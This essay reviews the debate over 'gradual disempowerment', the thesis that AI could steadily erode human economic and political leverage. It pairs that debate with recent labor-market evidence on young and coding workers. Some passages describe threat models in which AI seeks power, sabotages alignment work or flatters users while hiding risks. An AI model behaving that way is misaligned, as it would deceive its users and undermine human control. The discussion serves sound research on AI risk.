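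Davidson applies the same test to politics. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were truthful and did what they asked, because such systems would warn them. Only a few dozen people are in this position, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. He guesses that if AI is aligned, the disempowerment of everyone is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

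Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit answered that his thesis does not depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. If it means carrying out what all of humanity would want on careful reflection, he agrees that aligned AI would prevent the problem. Davidson understood the distinction, but even with the more modest kind of alignment, he was still much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

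A substantive disagreement remains about whom the AI would obey. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, whoever leads it. In his view, a president or chief executive already serves the organization at least as much as she directs it, and her formal power may not remain real. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend the money.

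The example of the king doesn't quite prove Kulveit's point. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly and gradually. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits, and later kings knew what had happened to Louis XVI in France. The monarchy does show that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, and Davidson needs to take this seriously when arguing about heads of state. But it isn't an example of power that ends up with nobody, because Parliament and the people behind it gained what the kings lost.

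Obedient AI could also follow unwise orders. If someone doesn't want to hear bad news or question her beliefs, her assistant can respect both wishes while she makes decisions that steadily reduce her influence. This possibility came up in the online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, along with an older argument by Christiano that the damage would be limited. If unaligned AI had 1 percent of the world's resources and used all of it to gain influence over the future, while people had 99 percent and used a tenth of theirs that way, the AI would end up with about 10 percent of the influence. People would lose a lot, but only once, and those who plan ahead would keep their influence.

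The same argument applies to careless users. If only one person in a hundred listened to good advice, the others might lose most of their say over the future, but humanity as a whole would not lose all of it. Power would again be concentrated, this time among the people who listened.

A comment on Mowshowitz's essay proposes solving the problem with corrigible AI, which roughly means AI that accepts correction from people and helps them keep control of it. This would address the drift that worries Kulveit if every important system were corrigible. But a police department's AI might be corrigible by the police chief and still give the public no more control than before.

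Davidson also built the best case he could for the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several countries, and AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. In his scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Firms that hand over more decisions to AI do better, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as the belief that an AI's projects are as worthwhile as their own. Some sensible investors keep their wealth, but they are a shrinking minority because they are less eager to found AI companies.

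This scenario depends on AI remaining slightly misaligned for years. Davidson thinks this may not last, because people would put millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If the systems were reasonably cooperative, they would improve one another's alignment. If they were not, the danger would be the familiar one, that AI sabotages the work and seeks power. But this argument assumes that people want better alignment, and the customers in his scenario prefer the flattering assistant. The market could keep AI slightly misaligned even after researchers had learned how to align it better.

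### Whether voters could stop it

Critics have asked why no politician would win by opposing gradual disempowerment. One commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper imagined a campaign against building gold statues to AI gods while everyone starves, and could not see why it would lose. Davidson adds that people would have time to respond to a slow process, which would become easier to understand as it went on, and would have AI to help them deal with it. A sudden coup or takeover, by contrast, might be impossible to reverse by the time people saw it.

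Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may see the problem and still fail to coordinate, because the companies that benefit will also be shaping policy and opinion. One of the researchers replied to the commenter that politicians already leave some harmful arrangements in place. He also said he could imagine serious disempowerment even if the critic's assumptions mostly held. He expected the first to fail would be the assumption that AI systems would not receive strong rights, especially to property, before people could rely on them. If an AI can own what it earns, Davidson's argument that all capital income goes to people no longer holds.

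Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* to how both Kulveit and colleagues' and Kasirzadeh's scenarios unfold. In each, every harm makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts the harms. Sociologists would expect protest, organized opposition and counter-opposition, different choices in different countries, and what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist threats to one's freedom. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

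People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail if its depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI rather than by the AI itself. The "We Must Act Now" statement is a mild example of acting on such an expectation.

He is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and why it might fail. But they mostly explain why it would be difficult once companies had grown rich and people had lost their jobs. His criticism applies most strongly to the early years, when most people still have jobs and can withhold their work. It offers only limited comfort, because conflict over AI could stop disempowerment but could also convince governments that they need more AI and fewer unreliable people.

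### Whether competition forces replacement

The thesis relies heavily on competition to explain why people who want to keep control would give it up anyway. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* illustrated this with two teams of people and AI. People are in charge of both teams at first, and the team that is more powerful after a week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same order but adds that the people must stay in charge. Team A wins, but its people are no longer in power.

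A critic answered that the extra condition may put team B at very little disadvantage. Its AI could run everything at full speed and compete just as hard, while people kept the final say over how to use its gains. Shareholders already have a similar role, since they don't run the company but can vote to replace its directors. The critic also asked why the loser had to disappear, since the second-best firm survives in most markets.

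Both sides accept that having people approve each decision would be slow, but they disagree about whether people can keep the final say without doing so. People would need AI that still defers to them after years of acting alone, and they would need to be able to tell whether it does. The defender thinks this assurance would be expensive and that teams willing to skip it would get ahead. If it were cheap, the gap in the earlier example might be a tenth of a point of growth a year instead of two, and people would still run about 49 percent of the economy after 50 years.

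Competition may also be weak in much of the economy. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, builds on William Baumol and William Bowen's observation that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger part of the economy, because their costs rise relative to those of other sectors. A string quartet, for instance, needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time. Much of the American economy already consists of inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidizes, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

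If Cowen is right, teachers, nurses and civil servants would keep their leverage longer than programmers. This would matter especially for the state, because its officials could still refuse orders. Armies might adopt AI sooner, because a government that tolerates inefficient schools might not risk having a slower army than its rival. But Cowen's argument is about speed, and a slow process could still lead to the same outcome.

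Cowen also replied directly to *Gradual Disempowerment*. According to Mowshowitz, Cowen assumed that people would own AI systems and so control them, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems acting together. Mowshowitz rejects both assumptions. He expects many owners to let their AI act on its own, because those who do will outcompete those who don't. But owners would have a strong reason to keep control if they could get the same results from an AI that still answered to them.

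### Attempts to model it

Researchers have begun to turn the thesis into models, though so far the models mostly organize the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the economic part as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, employers replace people in the jobs that once supported them, and people can no longer afford their basic needs. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional and involving many actors. It concludes that society would have to manage most of the risk late in the process, by controlling how it adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, because people want the AI that starts the process.

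This flowchart is close to the economists' account of displacement but ends in a worse outcome. Because it leaves out the state and culture, it can't test the claim that the systems make one another worse, which distinguishes Kulveit and colleagues' thesis from an ordinary forecast of falling wages. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a broader view that includes people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives. It proposes judging gradual disempowerment by whether people can keep or recover a meaningful say as they delegate more to AI. By this criterion, handing over a task does little harm if people can take it back, and the danger is losing the practical means to contest or replace the AI system.

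Ishizaki and Sugiyama present a mathematical model in which AI improves itself until it far surpasses people. They assume that nothing outside interferes except limits on resources. Jedlička criticizes this assumption because it excludes opposition that might change the result.

People's probabilities for the thesis are personal guesses. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* gave about 40 percent to either something like it or extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy, and about 10 percent to a direct takeover by scheming AI. This may be compatible with Davidson's seemingly opposite estimate that total disempowerment is ten times less likely than its rivals, because the commenter's 40 percent includes the concentration of power that Davidson counts as a rival.

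Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which governments can already measure. In 2022, it was 11.5 percent in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If it rose toward the share that oil states get from oil, about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. A higher share would mean that a government relied less on its citizens' wages, but citizens could still have as much say as before over how it spent the money.

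## Where the three causal accounts differ

Economists, ethicists and alignment researchers all describe people who lose leverage because someone can replace them cheaply. The accounts differ on what makes this possible and what it leads to. The table gives the most typical version of each.

| | Economists | Ethicists | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Machines become cheaper than people at particular tasks | Companies have power over people with few alternatives | AI becomes cheaper or better than people in almost every role, including making decisions |
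| Steps | Firms automate, the labor share falls, and wages fall too unless productivity, investment or new tasks make up for it | Companies buy work through intermediaries, switch suppliers at will, and use the resulting systems to monitor or cheapen other work | Firms, states and culture stop depending on people, strikes and votes lose force, and each failure worsens the others |
| Who loses power | Workers in automated tasks, perhaps eventually everyone who lives on wages | Data workers first, then other employees | Most people, perhaps everyone |
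| Who gains it | Owners of machines and compute | Technology companies and other employers | People who control AI, or institutions that nobody controls |
| When | Since the Industrial Revolution, with a collapse in wages only if machines can do nearly everything | Already | Gradually, as AI improves |
| What would interrupt it | New tasks, investment, AI that complements people, limits on automation | Organizing across borders, labor law that binds the client | Limits on what AI may own or decide, stronger democracy, though no complete plan exists |

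The columns hide some disagreement within each group, such as the one among economists over how far companies choose what to automate.

### The step they share

In the earlier examples, the price of a substitute, whether a machine or a labeler abroad, capped what an employer would pay. Kulveit and colleagues include this step too, since they expect unions to lose leverage when employers can use AI instead.

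*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, also takes much of its economics from economists. The idea of "worker-replacing" technological change comes from Korinek and Stiglitz. With a calculator, a person still decides which sum to do, whereas AI may both decide and calculate. The paper's chart of wages rising and then collapsing before full automation follows Korinek and Suh's simulations, so its agreement with these economists about wages is not independent confirmation. If Korinek's models are wrong about wages, the economic part of the paper's argument is undermined too, although the parts about soldiers and officials might still hold.

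Not all economists think a falling labor share is bad for workers. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialized economies it covers, the labor share is above the level at which wages would be highest. If so, technology that lowered the share would raise output enough for wages to rise.

This result assumes competitive markets. It may not hold where firms' use of market power lowers the labor share, which is the case ethicists usually discuss. *Resolving the automation paradox* also warns of political dangers, including threats to the stability of democracies, if workers own little of the capital. Workers could therefore earn more and still have less bargaining power.

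### Which way the cause runs

Ethicists generally argue that unequal power determines how companies use AI, while alignment researchers argue that the use of AI makes power unequal. Roytburg and Miller (2025) draw a similar contrast between ethics and AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They write that safety researchers often blame a failure on a badly specified goal, while ethicists blame social systems that reproduce old inequalities on a larger scale. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this description of safety research, because it can happen even if every AI has the goal its developers intended.

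Both accounts describe a loop, with causes running in both directions. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to influence laws and public attitudes, and note that AI companies already have reasons to resist regulation. Among the ethicists, Williams and colleagues point to Amazon's warehouse workers, who supply data for machines that may replace them. It is therefore useful to ask what each group would expect if half of the loop were missing.

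The thesis of gradual disempowerment predicts that competition from AI can hurt workers even without unequal power inside their firm. If workers own a firm and vote to keep their jobs, a competitor that replaces its staff with AI and cuts its prices still forces them to accept lower pay or lose customers.

An ethicist could reply that the competitor's advantage comes partly from the law. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that employers of people have to comply with minimum wages and safety standards and pay social contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Suppose a worker earns 15 an hour and taxes and contributions add 30 percent, so she costs her employer 19.50. A machine that costs 17 would replace her. If the machine carried the same 30 percent charge, it would cost 22.10 and she would keep her job, as she would if neither carried the charge. But a machine that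 costs 14 would replace her even with the charge, at 18.20.

Law and bargaining matter most while people and machines cost about the same, and less as machines get cheaper. If AI keeps getting cheaper, the ethicists' order of causes may fit the early years better, while the alignment researchers' order may fit the later ones.

The two groups also start from different views of the present. Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned" with what people want and explicitly leave aside whether those institutions are just. That question matters a great deal to the moderators in Nairobi, because a policy that only preserved the influence people have now would also preserve the gap between Meta's influence and theirs.

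### Kulveit's objections to economic models

Kulveit has also argued that most economists' work on a world with AGI misleads its readers. A model reduces the world to a handful of quantities and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, in his view, so the conclusions depend on what the economist assumed beforehand. He thinks several assumptions that work well among people would fail:

- Economists assume that consumers are human. If AI systems owned capital and spent it on goals of their own, this spending would count as consumption too, and an economy could grow without serving anyone.
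- They assume that people's preferences are fairly stable. Parents can usually change what a five-year-old wants, often just by explaining the consequences, because they understand so much more. Adults might be in the child's position with a far more capable AI.
- They assume secure property. Ownership is often an entry in a database, and it means something only while a government is able and willing to enforce it.
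- They separate capital from labor. A tractor makes few decisions and can't learn another job, and nobody can quickly make more people. AI systems can decide and learn as workers do, yet their owners can copy them like software.

Korinek's explanation of the subject reflects the last assumption. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he counted AI and robots as part of capital, so capital's share of income grows as they replace workers. This works well for predicting incomes while people own the AI, but it would work less well if some AI systems owned themselves.

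Kulveit's most specific objection concerns comparative advantage, the principle behind the trade-theory argument that AI should always leave people some work. Suppose an AI system can write 100 pages of advertising or keep 50 accounts in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or keep 2 accounts. The system gives up two pages for every account it keeps, but the person gives up only half a page, so she should do the accounts. The two accounts she keeps in an hour save the system 2.4 minutes, enough to write 4 pages. If a page sells for $5, an employer would pay her up to $20 an hour.

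This calculation assumes that the system can't write and keep accounts at the same time, but its owner can start a second copy. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, it can keep her two accounts for 4 cents, and no employer will pay her more than that. Keeping accounts is still her best option, as the principle predicts, but she can't live on what it pays. Kulveit estimates that if AI became as cheap a substitute for work in general as it already is for dull copywriting, wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage without contradicting the theory.

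He adds that she might not get even the 4 cents. Hiring anyone takes some trouble, and employers don't bother if the work is worth too little. This is one reason five-year-olds would be unemployable even if the law let them work. In a firm where AI systems did most of the work, a person might be too slow to keep up or unable to follow the messages the systems exchanged.

Economists can accept Kulveit's argument, and Restrepo's model already caps wages in a similar way. The dispute is over how cheap compute becomes. If chips and electricity stay scarce, an AI copy may cost far more than $1 an hour, and the worker's wage will be higher. Kulveit's argument is strongest against people who cite comparative advantage as reassurance without asking what the remaining work would pay.

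Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, defends a more hopeful view. People often object that horses must also have had some comparative advantage, yet engines replaced them. He answers that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. He also reports the objection that wages could still fall below what a person needs to live. *On comparative advantage and agi* uses horses to make the same point, since people still keep them for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car. No economic law guarantees that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that those jobs will pay enough.

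A sympathetic reader told Kulveit that he had not given a clear example of a model whose conclusion fails. The reader thought predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labor share would hold even if AIs became consumers or changed what people want. Kulveit named two examples, Acemoglu's low estimate and an essay on capital by the economist Philip Trammell. He gave Acemoglu's central assumptions roughly a one in a thousand chance of holding, but left the detailed criticism to others. He found it easier to name an economist who avoids these mistakes, and he named Korinek.

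Korinek's work with Suh shows more clearly than either of Kulveit's cases that a forecast of people's welfare can depend on secure property even when the forecast of wages doesn't. In their model, a single household grows richer because it owns the machines. If AI systems owned the machines instead, or if the government stopped enforcing the household's ownership, wages would collapse just as the model predicts, but the household would be poor.

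Kulveit also calculates that if a model leaves out ten considerations, each with a 40 percent chance of reversing the result, the result holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. The calculation treats the ten as independent and assumes that any one of them is enough to overturn the result. The reader objected that many of them would not be enough on their own.

Another reader thought Kulveit had missed the assumption of near-perfect competition. Most economic models make this assumption, but a few companies might dominate AI, especially the hardware. Ethicists would probably have started with this assumption.

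### Byrnes and the economists

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is harsher, arguing that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. Part of his argument is Kulveit's point about capital and labor. He adds that GDP is a poor measure of change, because a cheap new technology can transform daily life while barely showing up in GDP. He also thinks economists are so used to voluntary trade that they forget the strong have often found it more profitable to kill people and take their property.

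His most technical point is that the market for AGI might never settle at a stable price. Economists teach that more workers need not lower wages in the long run, because the newcomers also found companies and buy things. They also teach that many products get cheaper as firms make more of them. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so each new system would make the next one cheaper to build without making its work less valuable, and building more would always be profitable.

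A defender of economics answered that equilibrium only requires supply to match demand at today's price, and that economists routinely study markets where that price keeps changing. Costs could also rise with scale if chips or electricity became scarce. Byrnes doubted that scarcity would last, since the human brain is a capable computer that runs on sugar, water and oxygen. His example leaves open how quickly anyone could build such a computer.

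Not all the economists who replied to Byrnes were offended. One economics professor called his point about capital and labor particularly sound, and another economist seconded the whole argument. A third reader replied that doubts about superintelligence are common throughout academia and that a growing group of economists studies very powerful AI. Byrnes admitted that his tone had been too sarcastic and narrowed his complaint to economists who have never considered the possibility of AGI, excluding those who have considered it and think it is far off.

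That narrower complaint doesn't fit the economists in this debate, though it may well be fair to much of the profession. Restrepo built a model around AGI, and Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, a commentary published by the Federal Reserve's researchers, commend him for defining it in economic terms. The worry about force also has a precedent in economics. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that in 2018 Korinek and Stiglitz considered whether people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

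Some non-economists prefer to use economists' models. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* borrows one in which the work that machines can't do limits total output. If AI did all cognitive work, which the essay puts at about 30 percent of GDP, and nothing else improved, GDP would grow to at most about 1.4 times its present size. The essay also claims that AI can't affect jobs on a large scale for long without large productivity gains, because it is improving and getting cheaper so fast. Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies" are a counterexample for as long as AI remains only slightly cheaper than people.

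### Ethicists and safety researchers

Ethicists' best-known criticism of existential-risk research is that it is a distraction. As Roytburg and Miller summarize it, attention to unlikely but enormous catastrophes diverts talent, money and public concern from harms that marginalized people already suffer, and so postpones justice until the future danger has passed. Critics of the 2023 pause letter made a version of this argument about work when they mentioned the people who filter AI systems' outputs. On this view, a campaign against a future loss of human control does nothing for workers who have to watch violent videos now, and it may help companies advertise how powerful their products are.

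The criticism applies less well to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden AI takeover, because the gradual process begins with trends that ethicists themselves document, such as employers using software to weaken workers. Some remedies would also serve both groups. A union that can bargain over automation, for example, protects people now and keeps some of their leverage for later. But the overlap is partial, since Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure AI's share of GDP, which would do nothing for a labeler in Nairobi.

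Safety researchers complain in turn that ethicists' calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to carry out. This complaint has little force for data work, because paying people for the time they spend waiting for tasks is a precise demand that a company could meet without changing its models.

Roytburg and Miller measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. Using keyword lists and then a language model, they picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one field. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethicist, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels at random.

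The divide is probably real but narrower than the headline figure suggests. About half of the 4,564 authors had used both fields' vocabulary. The published percentages for the whole network, for safety and for ethics are exactly consistent with a calculation that used only two camps, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors out or assigned them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people who connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the top 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. With randomly shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence on a few people is unrelated to the divide.

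The study also doesn't establish how much the economics, ethics and alignment literatures on work draw on one another, because it counts co-authors rather than citations and covers no economists. Its definition of ethics centers on fairness, accountability and transparency, and includes little about pay. It leaves out the 2025 conference where Kulveit and colleagues published the shorter version of their paper.

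Judging roughly by their reference list, Kulveit and colleagues draw much more on economists than on the ethicists who study data work. They cite Korinek, Stiglitz, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal, but no work led by Acemoglu, Gray, Gebru or Miceli. They do cite a review of the ethics of recruiting with AI, as evidence that firms delegate hiring decisions.

Later writers have begun to join the literatures. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) combines gradual disempowerment with research by Acemoglu and others on the resource curse. It proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But it combines the two carelessly, stating that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Saudi Arabia's rulers have spent heavily on citizens who have little say in government, so a state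 that doesn't need its people's work may still spend money on them.

### Three factual disagreements

Some of the quarrel is about whose losses deserve attention first, and no data will settle that. Evidence can bear on three other points:

1. Does AI replace workers or weaken them in place? The task models trace most losses to work that passes from people to machines, while ethicists, like Leduc and Liu, expect many people to keep their jobs on worse terms. Falling employment in the jobs most exposed to AI would support the task models. Lower pay or closer monitoring of the same employees would support the ethicists.
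2. Does political power rest on being economically useful? Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to count for less once governments can do without voters' work and taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The history of voting rights, and of states that live on oil, can help to test both claims.
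3. Can money or ownership replace lost leverage? Korinek and Suh's household does well without wages because it owns the machines, and many economists would share the gains through taxes and transfers. Kulveit and colleagues object that if people came to live on payments from the state, the state would have economic leverage over them. It matters here whether people who already live on such payments have managed to defend them when a government wanted to cut them.

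## Whether AI is replacing workers or weakening them in their jobs

American payroll records to June 2026 show firms hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but no mass layoffs or falling pay in those jobs. Economists disagree about whether AI is the reason for the drop in hiring. A beginner's job that goes unfilled fits awkwardly into the dispute between economists who use task models and ethicists. The firm has not dismissed anyone, but a machine may now do the work a beginner would have done, and the beginner has one fewer employer to choose from.

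### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take on each occupation's tasks. The first results came out in August 2025 and a revised version a year later.

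Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Over the whole period, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent.

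The gap opened because firms hired less. Layoffs would have raised the rate at which young workers left their jobs, but that rate fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter on AI's effects, gives a reason why firms might shrink by hiring less even if AI were the cause. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale and lose the knowledge that makes AI useful to the firm, while a firm that waits for people to leave gets the same result in a few years. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

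The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on what people ask its chatbot Claude to do, and Claude classifies each use as either automating a task or helping someone with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both kinds of use at once. Where automating uses were one standard deviation more common, employment grew by about 10 percentage points less for 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points less for workers in their late twenties, and about the same for those over 40. For workers over 40, helpful uses went with slightly faster growth. The result for automating uses held up with newer data on Claude, but the raw pattern for helpful uses became mixed. These results roughly fit Brynjolfsson's distinction between imitating people and helping them, though Claude's users are not a sample of all workers and its classifications may be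 wrong.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not estimated what AI caused. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the size of the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups depends on which of these differences one controls for. The table gives this gap for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
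|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Controlling for education changes the estimates the most. Of the four that do so, only the estimate of 9.1 is statistically distinguishable from zero, and only by a lenient standard.

The gap narrows after allowing for education, and which estimate is better depends on why. If AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, then a high share of graduates is part of what makes a job exposed, and the larger gap is the better estimate. The smaller gap is better if something else, such as schooling lost in the pandemic, has hurt educated young people.

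The timing raises a similar problem. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic because their workers could work from home, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, a net loss of roughly 17. The relative decline also continued for more than three years after these jobs had returned to their earlier relative position, which a simple correction of the pandemic boom would not explain.

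A third doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the country. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, and could be zero, against 13 in the ADP data. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than others in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 survey, which may account for part of this difference. The evidence for a gap in office work is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the gap across the whole economy is uncertain.

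### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that economists have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. They suggest that firms with remote staff might prefer experienced people because managers find it harder to supervise beginners they rarely see, and because beginners learn more slowly away from colleagues. In one study they cite, software engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3 percent more feedback on their code.

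Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements, covering the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured the share of new hires who were junior and the share of advertisements that asked for no more than three years' experience. When analyzed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. When they analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

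Such a calculation can separate the effects of AI from those of remote work only through jobs where exposure to the two differs. Bank tellers and receptionists do work that is highly exposed to AI but must be done in person. Many lawyers and family therapists can work from home, and their jobs are less exposed to AI. If tellers fare worse, AI is the likelier cause, and if therapists do, remote work is. The two kinds of exposure are closely correlated (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order of occupations), so the answer depends on a minority of jobs.

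Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at those jobs and found that young workers in exposed occupations fell behind even where nobody can work from home. When they used Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap barely narrowed, as the table above shows. When they replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a lower share of juniors among new hires. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data. Résumés and job advertisements may cover different firms from ADP's, and Lambert and Schindler define a junior by position as well as work history, whereas the replication used age.

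In one test, Lambert and Schindler measure remote work by job adverts instead of estimated exposure. Among firms and regions with a similar mix of occupations, those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than those that had not. This is good evidence that remote work matters, but it doesn't rule out AI, because firms that went remote early were also more likely to adopt AI afterwards, according to research that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Lambert and Schindler don't claim to rule it out. Their paper covers only the balance between junior and senior hires up to 2025, and it has not been peer reviewed.

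Others doubt AI's role because of the timing. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* notes that only 3.7 percent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when recent graduates had already been losing ground for years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to hold jobs exposed to AI.

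These are good arguments against blaming AI for all of the weak job market for young people. They are less convincing against the gap in the payroll data, which compares young people with one another and was still widening in 2026, when far more firms used AI.

Remote work probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring and AI part of the rest, but neither data set is enough to determine how much each contributed.

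### Programmers

If AI is affecting workers, the effect should appear first in programming. More than a third of the requests in Anthropic's early data on Claude concerned computing jobs, which employ 3.4 percent of American workers. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the government's monthly household survey to follow "coders", workers in occupations where programming is an important skill, who make up about 3.7 percent of employment.

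Coder employment grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent after it. Some of that slowdown could come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders, since technology firms hired heavily in the pandemic and then stopped. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how many coders there would have been if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. If half of all coders worked in an industry that grew by 4 percent and half in one that didn't grow, coder employment should have risen by 2 percent. Anything below that means firms were choosing to employ fewer coders relative to other staff.

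By this estimate, something specific to coders has slowed their employment growth by about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs that firms would otherwise have added. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated that many jobs, because many would-be coders will have found other work. They ran the same test on the occupations least exposed to AI and found no consistent slowdown, which supports the view that AI caused the slowdown among coders.

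When Crane and Soto widened or narrowed the group counted as coders by a quarter, their estimates mostly kept the same direction, but about half lost statistical significance. A test dated the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, though the gap widened mainly in mid-2024. A US tax change that made software development more expensive also took effect in 2022. AI as Normal Technology adds that some of the missing coders may have become self-employed.

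Crane and Soto also applied their method to earlier technologies. The best-known case is bank tellers. Their numbers held steady for decades after cash machines arrived, and people often cite them to show that automation needn't eliminate jobs. But if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce, their numbers would have grown dramatically. Employment in an occupation can therefore stay stable despite large displacement if the industry grows enough to make up for it.

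They also found a weakness in the exposure ratings that many of these studies use. Two common ratings, one made by GPT-4 and one based on actual use of Claude, agree only about half the time on which jobs belong in the most exposed fifth. The GPT-4 rating also predates most current AI systems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results with both ratings, which is reassuring.

### The whole economy and the labor share

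Researchers have not yet found an effect on total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, on the assumption that mass automation would move people out of the jobs AI can do. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was in wide use. It also found no visible connection between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the same researchers described the labor market as broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

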